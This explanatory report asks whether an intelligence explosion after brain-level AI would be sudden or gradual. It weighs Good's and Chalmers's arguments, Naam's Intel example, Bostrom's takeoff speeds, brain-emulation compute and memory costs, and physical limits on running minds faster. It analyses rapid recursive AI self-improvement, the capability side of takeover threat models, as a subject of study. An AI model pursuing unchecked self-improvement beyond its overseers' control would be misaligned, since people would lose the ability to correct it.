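# Whether an intelligence explosion would be sudden or gradual after brain-level AI is reached

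## What the question is, and why one digital brain might change little

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with each round of improvement speeding up the next. Writers disagree about whether one will happen and how long it would take. Suppose a computer does the mental work of one adult human at about the same speed. Such a system is brain-level AI, whether its makers copied a brain or trained a program from scratch. On the day it starts running, the world has one more ordinary mind. The question is whether machine intelligence would then far surpass ours within months or improve gradually over many years.

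People have argued about this for sixty years without settling it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues list the speed of capability gain among the points on which experts disagree. They regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains.

### Good's argument and its hidden step

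The classic case for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

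In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For a small percentage more, they could build a "baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Science would then become "explosive", meaning that it would advance far faster than ever before. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but by 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the century ended. Both dates passed without one, which counts against his forecasts of when the first machine would arrive but leaves open what would follow its arrival.

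Good's argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone, which brain-level AI would not. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning about machines designing machines supports the move from AI+ to AI++. For the move from AI to AI+, Chalmers appeals mainly to the way computer technology always advances, which makes it natural to expect AI+ soon after AI. The computer in the plain case is AI but not yet AI+, so its next step is the one Good's argument supports least.

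The British scientist B. V. Bowden raised this difficulty on television in August 1962, when he said that a machine merely as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He did not explain the factor of two, and it is hard to see what could justify it. Twice the money might buy a second ordinary mind, or the same mind at twice the speed, but neither would far surpass Newton.

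The words "any man" also mean that the machine is compared with one person at a time. But thousands of specialists design computers and AI systems together, using tools made by many thousands of others. A machine that outdoes each of these people individually may still fall well short of all of them combined. An explosion starting from brain-level AI would therefore require a machine as able as one human to improve on what thousands of humans built together. Later writers sometimes set a much more demanding standard than surpassing the cleverest individual. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, describe an intelligence explosion as leading from human-level AI to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole".

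### One more researcher in a large field

The first argument for the gradual view is that one brain-level AI would add very little to the existing research workforce. In a field of 10,000 researchers (a number chosen only for illustration), it would increase the workforce by 0.01 percent. If progress were proportional to headcount, the field would finish a year's work about 53 minutes early. If the AI worked day and night, and so counted as about four people on forty-hour weeks, the gain would still be under four hours.

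Ramez Naam makes this argument with real organisations in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Naam, a novelist who writes about brain implants and uploaded minds, thinks digital minds are possible but doubts that they would lead to a runaway increase in intelligence. He points out that corporations already have far more than human intelligence, and that many of them work on making themselves more capable. His favourite example is Intel, which uses the brainpower of tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors. Those processors run better design software, which helps to produce the next generation. Despite this feedback loop, the time Intel's chips took to double in performance stayed roughly constant. Naam expects the first smarter-than-human AI to be far less capable than the tens or hundreds of thousands of minds behind it.

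Intel shows that a group with great collective intelligence can improve its own tools without setting off runaway growth. Better chips give Intel's engineers better tools, but the engineers still think at the same speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, works through a similar case. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak takes a very long time to have a noticeable effect. An AI that designs better AI is different because it produces something that can do the design work itself. Intel's record is therefore good evidence about companies whose products help their staff a little, but weaker evidence about a company whose products could replace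 its staff.

The economist Robin Hanson does not find the difference so large. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the pair's long dispute on the subject, he argued that groups of tools that help improve one another do set off bursts of progress, but that these bursts usually end quickly.

In a short forum post, *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, jpaulson (2014) claimed that the first human-level AIs were unlikely to undergo an intelligence explosion. The first argument was about speed. One of the largest computers in the world had taken 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, so a mind running on it would think 2,400 times slower than a person. (A commenter noted that the simulation covered only 1% of the neocortex, which makes the shortfall worse.) If the first such minds are that slow, the approach to brain level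 almost has to be gradual, since a mind at a hundredth of human speed does about a hundredth of a researcher's work. But this obstacle is gone once a machine thinks in real time, so the argument applies more to the approach than to what comes after. It also fits emulated brains much better than the trained systems that came first, which write faster than any person.

jpaulson doubts that an AI would gain much from reading its own code, since people can buy a readout of their own DNA for a few thousand dollars and nobody has used one to start an intelligence explosion. The replies under the post answer this fairly well. Being able to change the code matters more than being able to read it, and people cannot rewrite a living brain. DNA is also a recipe for growing a brain and reveals little about how the brain thinks. Most importantly, someone who alters a few letters of DNA must wait years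 to learn whether the resulting child is cleverer, while a programmer can often test a change the same day. Part of jpaulson's point still stands, however. He describes the output of machine learning as basically a black box, and an AI that could alter every number inside itself might have no idea which ones to alter.

His last argument is that ideas get harder to find. An AI that thinks of one improvement to its code may not think of another tomorrow, and it will use up the easy ones first. A commenter replied that a cleverer AI also finds more things easy, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger, and saw no obviously correct answer. Naam develops the same worry with calculations of shrinking gains. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is the most serious objection in the post, and it would apply to a million digital researchers as much as to one.

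One reply to the one-researcher argument is that people can copy, speed up and edit software, but not a brain. Bowden's usual method, raising a person, takes about twenty years per brain, and each new brain has to learn from scratch. A copy of a trained or emulated mind starts with everything the original knew and needs only more hardware. If there is a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power already exists than one such mind needs, the copies could start work at once. Naam accepts that an uploaded brain could be backed up, copied and sped up as faster hardware came along. But if so, the AI with the good job offers could accept all of them by running a copy of itself for each job.

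So a digital brain may amount to only "one more researcher" for a very short time, though the reply gives no estimate of how long. Two copies running at double speed would add the equivalent of four researchers to the field of 10,000, too few for anyone to notice, while a million copies would far outnumber the existing researchers. A commenter on the forum post expected any human-level AI to run at twice human speed within eighteen months because chips keep improving. jpaulson objected that chip makers were by then adding more processor cores rather than making faster ones. Others answered that the brain works in parallel, so more cores would be enough. These disputes are about quantities, so knowing that software is easy to copy does not settle them.

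### What counts as sudden

The step from brain-level AI to AI far beyond any human is sudden if it takes less than about a year, and gradual if it takes several years or more. A step that takes a year or two could be called either.

The best-known classification of takeoffs, the shift from human-level to far superhuman machines, is Bostrom's. *Superintelligence 6* defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. This report's one-year line between sudden and gradual falls within Bostrom's moderate range. Takeoffs of four months and eight years are both moderate by his definition, but this report calls the first sudden and the second gradual. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* uses "hard" for a takeoff that lasts minutes, days or months. Two people who both expect a takeoff to last six months can therefore seem to disagree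 because they define the terms differently.

The fast band has attracted the most disbelief. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "simply absurd" to expect AI research to go from clearly subhuman to obviously superhuman results in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. The essay allows that human-level AI might change this to some degree. That is quite a large concession, since the pace of science depends partly on the speed of human thought. Even if the fast band is ruled out, the change could still be sudden. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a more recent paper, contends that AI that can replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into "years or months", a range that spans the line between gradual and sudden.

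Bostrom himself thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, without ruling out a slow one. He reasoned from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise after AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and people, and later because the system would do much of the work itself. He thought recalcitrance might also fall, because a project could buy more hardware or let its AI read the whole internet.

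The reading guide finds the case weak. Developers would surely have used cheap hardware and existing text on the way to human level, so it is unclear why these gains would still be available afterwards. Language models support this objection, since their developers trained them on a large part of the internet while they were still far below human level at most work. The guide also objects that effort on many projects increases constantly without any one of them coming to rival the rest of the world in useful work. This is the one-researcher argument applied to a whole project, and Bostrom's ratio cannot be used to answer it until someone estimates the numerator.

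### Four quantities to count

Those numbers come from four things. They are how many copies of the mind are running, how fast each one runs compared with a person, how talented each one is, and how long a mind takes to develop before it can do research at all. As a first approximation:

research effort = copies × speed × talent, once the mind is mature

with talent measured in average researchers. Brain-level AI in the plain case scores one on each count. A thousand copies at ten times human speed, with average talent, supply the effort of 10,000 researchers and double the imaginary field. If the mind they share is worth two average researchers, they supply 20,000. The product is generous, because people who work at the same time get in one another's way and repeat one another's work, and digital minds may do so too.

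Unlike the rest, maturity acts as a delay. A digital mind that needed eighteen years of experience before it could do research would contribute nothing for that long if it ran in real time. At ten times that speed, the wait would be under two years. Its makers would have to wait only once, because every later copy could start from the mature mind.

Counting effort also avoids a dispute over what "intelligence" means. Chalmers assumes that speed alone does not make a system more intelligent. By that definition, an ordinary mind running a thousand times faster than a living one is still only AI, even though it does a thousand years of thinking in one year. Effort is also not the same as progress. An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay noted that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

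The four quantities may differ between kinds of brain-level AI. One kind is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular or typical brain, detailed enough to behave as the brain would. Chalmers argues that this is possible because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would be AI. An emulation of an adult would start with that adult's knowledge and talent, so its abilities would depend heavily on whose brain it was. Its makers might understand very little of how it worked, and so find it hard to improve by editing.

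The other kind is the trained system, which starts out knowing nothing and learns from data and reward. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be something like this, a vast artificial neural network taught much like a child. The development time of such a system is the length of its training, and its talent depends on its design and data instead of on a donor. An emulation running in real time would be equivalent to one more person, but there is no reason for a trained system's abilities to be in human proportions. A commenter on the reading guide argued that a machine that reached human-level quality of thought when it was already far ahead in reading speed and memory would surpass any human as soon as it did so.

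## What it takes to run one human brain in real time

If an emulation of a person's brain behaves as the brain would, it can do that person's work, and nobody needs a theory of intelligence to show this. The amount of hardware it needs would determine whether its owners could afford a second one.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. They use "emulation" for a model that reproduces the inner causes of behaviour, and "simulation" for one that only matches the outward behaviour. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. By that standard, everything researchers have run at human scale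 so far is a simulation.

### From a scan to a running model

An emulation begins with a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software lines up the pictures, follows every neuron from one section to the next and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. People then check and correct the tracing to produce a finished wiring diagram, called a connectome.

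According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. A human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about a cubic millimetre. When the team that imaged it released the data, they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

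A wiring diagram does not show what a neuron does with the signals it receives. For that the modellers need a rule, which can be crude or detailed. One of the simplest is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which has a single equation:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting level, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. Simulating this takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations for each millisecond of brain time. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, includes the sodium and potassium currents that produce a real spike, and it takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations. Modellers can also divide a neuron into several compartments, each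 with its own voltage, because the branches of a real neuron do some computing too.

The model then runs in small steps, typically a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At each step the computer updates the voltage of every neuron, finds the ones that have fired, passes their spikes along the wiring and updates the synapses. To run in real time, it must complete 10,000 steps every second, including the time its chips spend waiting for one another's messages. The model also needs sights and sounds as input and a way to turn its output into action, though researchers disagree about how closely a simulated body would have to match the original.

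### Signalling and learning

This section has so far covered only signalling, which takes milliseconds. Learning is slower and works by changing the connections between neurons. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form and old ones disappear over days and weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues leave these slow changes out of both scenarios for which they estimate computing needs, and they point out that an emulation without them could not form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post that builds on their work, suggests that a brain model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer.

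A simulated brain whose synapses stayed fixed could not do research. It might check a line of algebra, but it would lose the result before it could build on it. It could write notes, but it would have to understand each one afresh, and learning a new method takes much longer than its memory would last. Trained language models also keep their connections fixed while people use them, but they can do useful research work because their developers trained them to work from a long written record, all of which they can consult as they go. A brain has no such record and relies on changes in its synapses to remember what it was doing an hour ago.

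According to an estimate in the forum post, adding learning would only roughly double the arithmetic and memory needed for each synapse. The hard part is finding out the rules of learning. Microscopes that can map every synapse in a piece of brain destroy the tissue, so researchers see each synapse once and cannot watch it change over a day. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not learn as they would in a living brain.

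One approach would be to grow neurons, stimulate them in known ways, then take them apart to see what changed. The same author estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be needed. The rules also seem to depend on fine chemical detail, since sedatives and lost sleep both impair memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisably the same but with a different temperament and way of learning. It might also be effectively drunk or insane, which would make it useless as a researcher however fast it ran.

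### Why the compute estimates differ by a factor of 14,000

The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15, or a million billion, was more likely than not sufficient. The data files behind the 2025 report give a total of about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a detailed emulation.

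The larger number assumes neurons with five compartments each, and synapses whose strength varies over short periods with recent use:

neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses therefore account for about 98% of the computation. Each one needs about eight operations at every step, 10,000 times a second. Nearly all of those operations update synapses where nothing is happening, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average. If each synapse instead carried one signal a second and the computer spent six operations on it, the total would be about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's number. This calculation is crude, but most of the gap seems to come from how often the computer updates each synapse and how much detail it keeps.

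The two estimates also measure different things. Carlsmith's covers any program that can do the brain's work, while an emulation has to do that work the way the brain does, including any biological detail that contributes nothing to thinking. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar distinction in 2005. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he estimated that modeling every synapse would take about 10^19 calculations a second, but that 10^16 would be enough to match the function of each brain region.

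Even the detailed figure could be far too low, since nobody knows how much biology an emulation must include. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gave estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three of them, which appear below beside the others.

| What the computer reproduces | FLOP/s | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
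| The brain's abilities, by any method | 10^15 | Carlsmith |
| The function of each brain region | 10^16 | Kurzweil |
| A network of spiking neurons | 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Five-compartment neurons and variable synapses | 1.4 × 10^19 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| The detailed electrical behaviour of cells | 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| The chemistry inside cells | 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom |

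Carlsmith's figure roughly equals the peak rate of a single H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI hardware. If he is right, one chip can already do arithmetic fast enough to match a human mind. But in his full report for Open Philanthropy, he warned that the computer would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it, and that someone would have to create the program. He did not discuss how hard creating it might be.

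### Memory sets the price

The forum post converts the detailed figure into a number of chips and a cost in dollars. Its author calls the estimates rough and made them with help from Claude, an AI model, so each step is worth checking.

Much of an H100's peak speed comes from circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers. These circuits suit language models but don't help simulate a brain's scattered signals, which the chip can process at only about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At that rate, reaching the required 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would take about 209,000 chips. The chips would also have to fetch the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, which raises the estimate to between 400,000 and a million chips.

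The computer can do less arithmetic by updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it. Between signals, the synapse's state fades along a known curve, so the computer can work out the current value in one calculation of about 100 operations instead of thousands of small steps. At one signal a second, this cuts the arithmetic for synapses about 800-fold. The saving for the whole brain is smaller, perhaps 10- to 50-fold, because the neurons still need an update at every step and the chips still have to exchange messages. If the simulation also used less precise numbers, the arithmetic would need only about 5,000 H100s, even with learning added back in.

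A quiet synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer must still store its strength, its recent history and the address of the neuron it leads to. The author estimates that this takes about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes, for the whole brain. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one brain would fill about 40,000 of them. If engineers could delete the weakest synapses without harm, the total might fall to two petabytes or even one, which the author rounds to 20,000 and 10,000 chips. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour.

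*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web version of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), puts the needs of a human-scale model at one to three petabytes of memory and about 10^19 FLOP/s. At 80 gigabytes a chip, that is 12,500 to 37,500 chips, very close to the forum range. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the report's project lead, also gives 20,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum author took the neuron and synapse figures from the same report and Schons's 20,000 assumes the simplest possible neurons. Schons also expects those chips to spend most of their time moving data, so the model might still run slower than real time.

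The middle estimate may be too low, because it relies on deleting synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Without the deletions, the price is $80,000 an hour. If the learning rules need more precise numbers, the total storage becomes 4.5 petabytes, or about 56,000 chips. Storage also grows in proportion to the number of synapses, and estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. But newer chips hold more. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes would fit on about 12,000 of them. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which is enough to store one brain by this estimate.

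At $40,000 an hour, an emulation running day and night in real time would cost about $350 million a year and do the work of roughly four people on forty-hour weeks. The forum author compares it with a senior professional at $200 an hour, 1/200 of the emulation's hourly cost. Running the emulation faster would narrow the gap somewhat, but at prices near this a laboratory would hire people instead. An emulation on present hardware is therefore the strongest case for the one-researcher argument, because it adds one ordinary mind to the field at a very high cost.

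Emulations might come to need much less computing power. Engineers could record the activity of an emulation and train a smaller network to imitate it, and Carlsmith's figure suggests that there is room for a large reduction. The forum author thinks this could work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but is much less confident that it would capture how someone's thinking develops over months, which research requires.

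### How far simulation has come

The 40-minute run behind jpaulson's claim about slow minds was done in 2013 on Japan's K computer. It modelled about 1.7 billion neurons, or about 2% of the brain's total, rather than the 1% of the neocortex that a commenter mentioned. Another team later used the K computer to simulate 68 billion neurons of the human cerebellum, 578 times slower than real time. The cerebellum suits such a large simulation because it holds most of the brain's neurons, but these have few connections, only about 80 each in that model.

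In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China published a simulation with all 86 billion neurons of the human brain, running on about 14,000 graphics chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slower speed, five minutes of brain activity take about ten hours. The chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

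The Fudan model has the right number of neurons, but it does not emulate a particular person's brain. The team inferred the wiring from brain scans in blocks three millimetres across, each containing an enormous number of cells, and gave every neuron about 600 synapses on average. Schons puts the true number at five to ten times that. The model reproduced some patterns of activity from the scans, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, which is a respectable fit to low-resolution data but not evidence that the model could think.

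Even small brains are hard to simulate, because size is only a small part of the problem. Scientists have spent more than 25 years trying and failing to simulate the roundworm's brain, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. Schons points out that computers of the 1980s could have run its 300 neurons, but researchers lack the data to set each neuron's properties correctly. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, while it is held still. One recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements but keeps its connections fixed and cannot learn.

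Simulation of the fly brain is further along in some ways. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model from the fly brain's complete wiring diagram, sent sugar signals to its taste neurons and got activity that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced feeding and grooming, but the researchers had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. The mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and Schons describes models of single regions of it, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

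Schons guesses that a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could exist within three to eight years. He guesses that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. He expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain, not a copy of any one person. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human brain simulation a few decades away.

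A long wait for the data makes a sudden change more likely once an emulation arrives. If hardware were the last thing missing, the first emulation would use all the computing power anyone could gather, and copies would appear only as chips became cheaper. But if scientists are still working out the learning rules in the 2040s, computers will have had twenty more years to improve. Between 2004 and El Capitan, the memory of a leading supercomputer grew about 540-fold. Another twenty years at that rate would give one machine enough memory for about 800 brains of 3.5 petabytes each, and its owners could fill it as soon as the first emulation worked. This surplus would be a hardware overhang, though memory speed and the links between chips have improved more slowly than the chips' arithmetic.

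### What a trained system needs instead

The forum post assumes that one instance of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 H100s. The 20,000 chips that would hold one emulated brain could then run 1,250 to 2,500 instances. If future models need 100 chips each, the number falls to about 200. These counts are probably low, because one set of chips usually serves many conversations at once.

The difference in price is larger still. A 2,000-word memo costs a few cents at the rates AI companies charge, while an emulation would spend several hours on it at $40,000 an hour, or about a million times as much. This comparison overstates the language model's advantage if its memo is worse than the person's, and producing a memo cheaply is not the same as doing a researcher's whole job cheaply. Even so, a trained system could make a hundred attempts and discard ninety-nine for far less than the cost of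 one emulated attempt.

Trained AI also reached research work before emulations did. Language models already write software and help with experiments, and emulation research depends on trained systems. Google's PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons through brain images, reportedly lets people check a connectome 84 times as fast. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge using language models to search the literature, extract data from papers and draft parts of their report. Emulation is unlikely to overtake trained AI, and a sudden intelligence explosion could be over before the first human emulation is ready. The forum author estimates that even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least about another year, because neurons take months to mature in a dish and the method would need testing on mice before anyone risked a human brain.

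Owners can copy trained AI systems, as they could emulations, and the hardware each copy needs limits how many can work at once. Trained systems need much less hardware per copy, which makes a sudden change easier to imagine with them than with emulations on today's chips. However, a working emulation would have a person's ability to learn from experience and carry a project through for years, whereas a trained system has only the abilities its training happened to produce, and developers have to test for each of them. If trained AI stalled short of brain level, emulation would still offer a way forward, because it requires scientists to understand neurons but not intelligence.

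## Running one mind faster

The serial speed-up is how many times faster than real time a single mind runs. With a speed-up of ten, one researcher does ten years of thinking in a year. Ten ordinary researchers also do ten years of thinking in a year, but they all start from the same point, whereas the fast researcher begins its second year of thought knowing everything it learned in the first.

### The four-year sum

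Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" alongside Good's intelligence explosion and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that brain-level AI takes over the work of designing them. After two years the AI moves to chips that are twice as fast. It can now do two years of design work in one year, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on:

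2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms, but they add up to only four years, by which time the speed would have passed any finite value. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near that limit.

When the AI runs at s times human speed, 4/s years remain before it reaches the limit. It takes two years to reach double speed and about 3.6 years to reach ten times, while everything beyond a thousand times happens in the last day and a half. Judged by the one-year line, most of the process is gradual and only the end is abrupt. An AI that started at ten times human speed would reach the limit in under five months, so how sudden the process is depends heavily on how fast the first brain-level AI runs.

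Several of the argument's assumptions are shaky. The two-year doubling comes from Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip, and the speed at which a chip does one operation after another has barely increased since about 2004. The argument also depends on each doubling taking the same amount of thought. If each took twice as much as the last, the AI's growing speed would cancel the growing difficulty, and every doubling would still take two years. Finally, the argument requires the AI to replace everyone who designs chips and the machines that make them, which one brain-level AI could not do.

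The least plausible assumption is that thinking is the only part of chip development that takes time. Designers send a finished design to a factory and wait about three months for the first chips. Then they test the chips, correct the mistakes and often wait again. A new generation may also need a new factory, which takes years to build. Suppose the two years per doubling consist of 1.4 years of thinking and 0.6 years of waiting, and only the thinking speeds up. The doublings then take 2, 1.3, 0.95 and 0.78 years, and they never fall below 0.6. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take almost nine years. That would still be remarkable, but it is gradual, and the doublings no longer converge on a limit point.

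The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a version of the sum as a teenager in 1996, but moved away from it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role. He thought better algorithms would probably matter more, and that an AI trying to expand quickly would spread onto existing computers before waiting for new ones to be made.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who studies the mathematical theory of intelligence, separated speed from intelligence more carefully in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers's paper. He imagined a society of minds living inside a computer. If the computer ran faster, speeding up the minds and their simulated world together, they would have the same thoughts in the same order, and only people outside would notice a change. A speed explosion would therefore make the same minds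 do the same things sooner, while an intelligence explosion would produce minds that can do things the originals could not.

Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, though he thinks they would work well together. In his example, a machine needs two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten rounds, the machine would be about a thousand times as fast as the original but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so nearly all the early gain would be in speed. The difference might not matter much to people outside the computer if the fast minds could do their work without waiting for anything beyond it.

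### Where the millionfold figure comes from

Estimates of how fast a digital mind could run usually start from how slow neurons are. According to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, or ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at about 300 million metres a second, or 2.5 million times faster. A millionfold speed-up can seem conservative compared with these ratios.

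*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post that reproduces another passage from Bostrom, says that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic mostly holds up, since a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, which would take 8.8 hours at that speed. But the passage also says that a friend's dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours at 10,000 times human speed, when a fall from a metre up would seem to last about 75 minutes.

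But a processor does much less in one cycle, in which a circuit might add two numbers, than a person does in one thought. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to allow for this by assuming that the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes a second. A fast neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so a mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person on hardware that existed in 2025.

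The supplement presents this as a claim about what is physically possible, not a prediction about emulations. The thousand operations cover passing on a spike but not determining whether a neuron fires, although the supplement says it would be surprising if that took a much longer chain. It also acknowledges that the simplest machine of this kind, with the rules for every neuron built into fixed circuits, could not learn. Like any brain with frozen synapses, such a machine would be useless for research. A more important gap in practice is that the estimate assumes every neuron has its own transistors, whereas a chip in a present-day data centre would have to update millions of neurons.

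### How much time each step allows

An emulation running in real time has 100 microseconds for each of its 10,000 steps a second. To run N times faster, its computer has

100 ÷ N microseconds per step

for the same work, including the messages between chips.

In the 2026 estimate, one emulation needs 20,000 H100 chips, each holding about 4.3 million neurons. Updating one neuron takes about 345 operations, so each chip must do roughly 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 can do 130 trillion of these operations a second if it uses less precise numbers. Updating the neurons alone therefore takes about 11 microseconds per step, which limits how fast the emulation can run.

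| Speed-up | Time per step | What fits into it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | The neuron updates, with 89 microseconds to spare |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | The neuron updates, with 9 microseconds for synapses and messages |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | Less than the neuron updates |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | About one message to another chip and back |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 20 cycles of a 2 GHz processor |
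| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | A fifth of one cycle |

Even if messages between chips took no time, this fleet could not run faster than 100/11, or about nine, times real time. The estimate gives five times real time as a plausible speed, but that may be generous because chips seldom reach their peak rate on real work.

Buying more chips would help for a while. With ten times as many, each chip would hold a tenth of the neurons and update them in 1.1 microseconds. But a message still needs about a microsecond to get to another chip and back. If every step includes one such exchange, and the synapses take no time, a fleet of F chips can reach at most

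N = 100 ÷ (11 × 20,000/F + 1)

which is about 8 for 20,000 chips and 48 for 200,000. No fleet, however large, would reach 100. Engineers could loosen this limit somewhat. Signals in a living brain can take several milliseconds to travel between distant regions, so chips that hold distant regions would not need to exchange messages at every step. Chips that hold neighbouring tissue would still have to keep closely in step.

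The size of the machine also reduces the advantage of electronic signals. The fastest nerve fibre would carry a signal across a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre crosses a 100-metre data hall in half a microsecond, which is 2,500 times quicker. The light travels more than a million times faster than the nerve signal, but it has to cover a distance several hundred times longer. A millionfold speed-up would need a machine almost as compact as the brain it copied, made of parts that nobody yet knows how to build.

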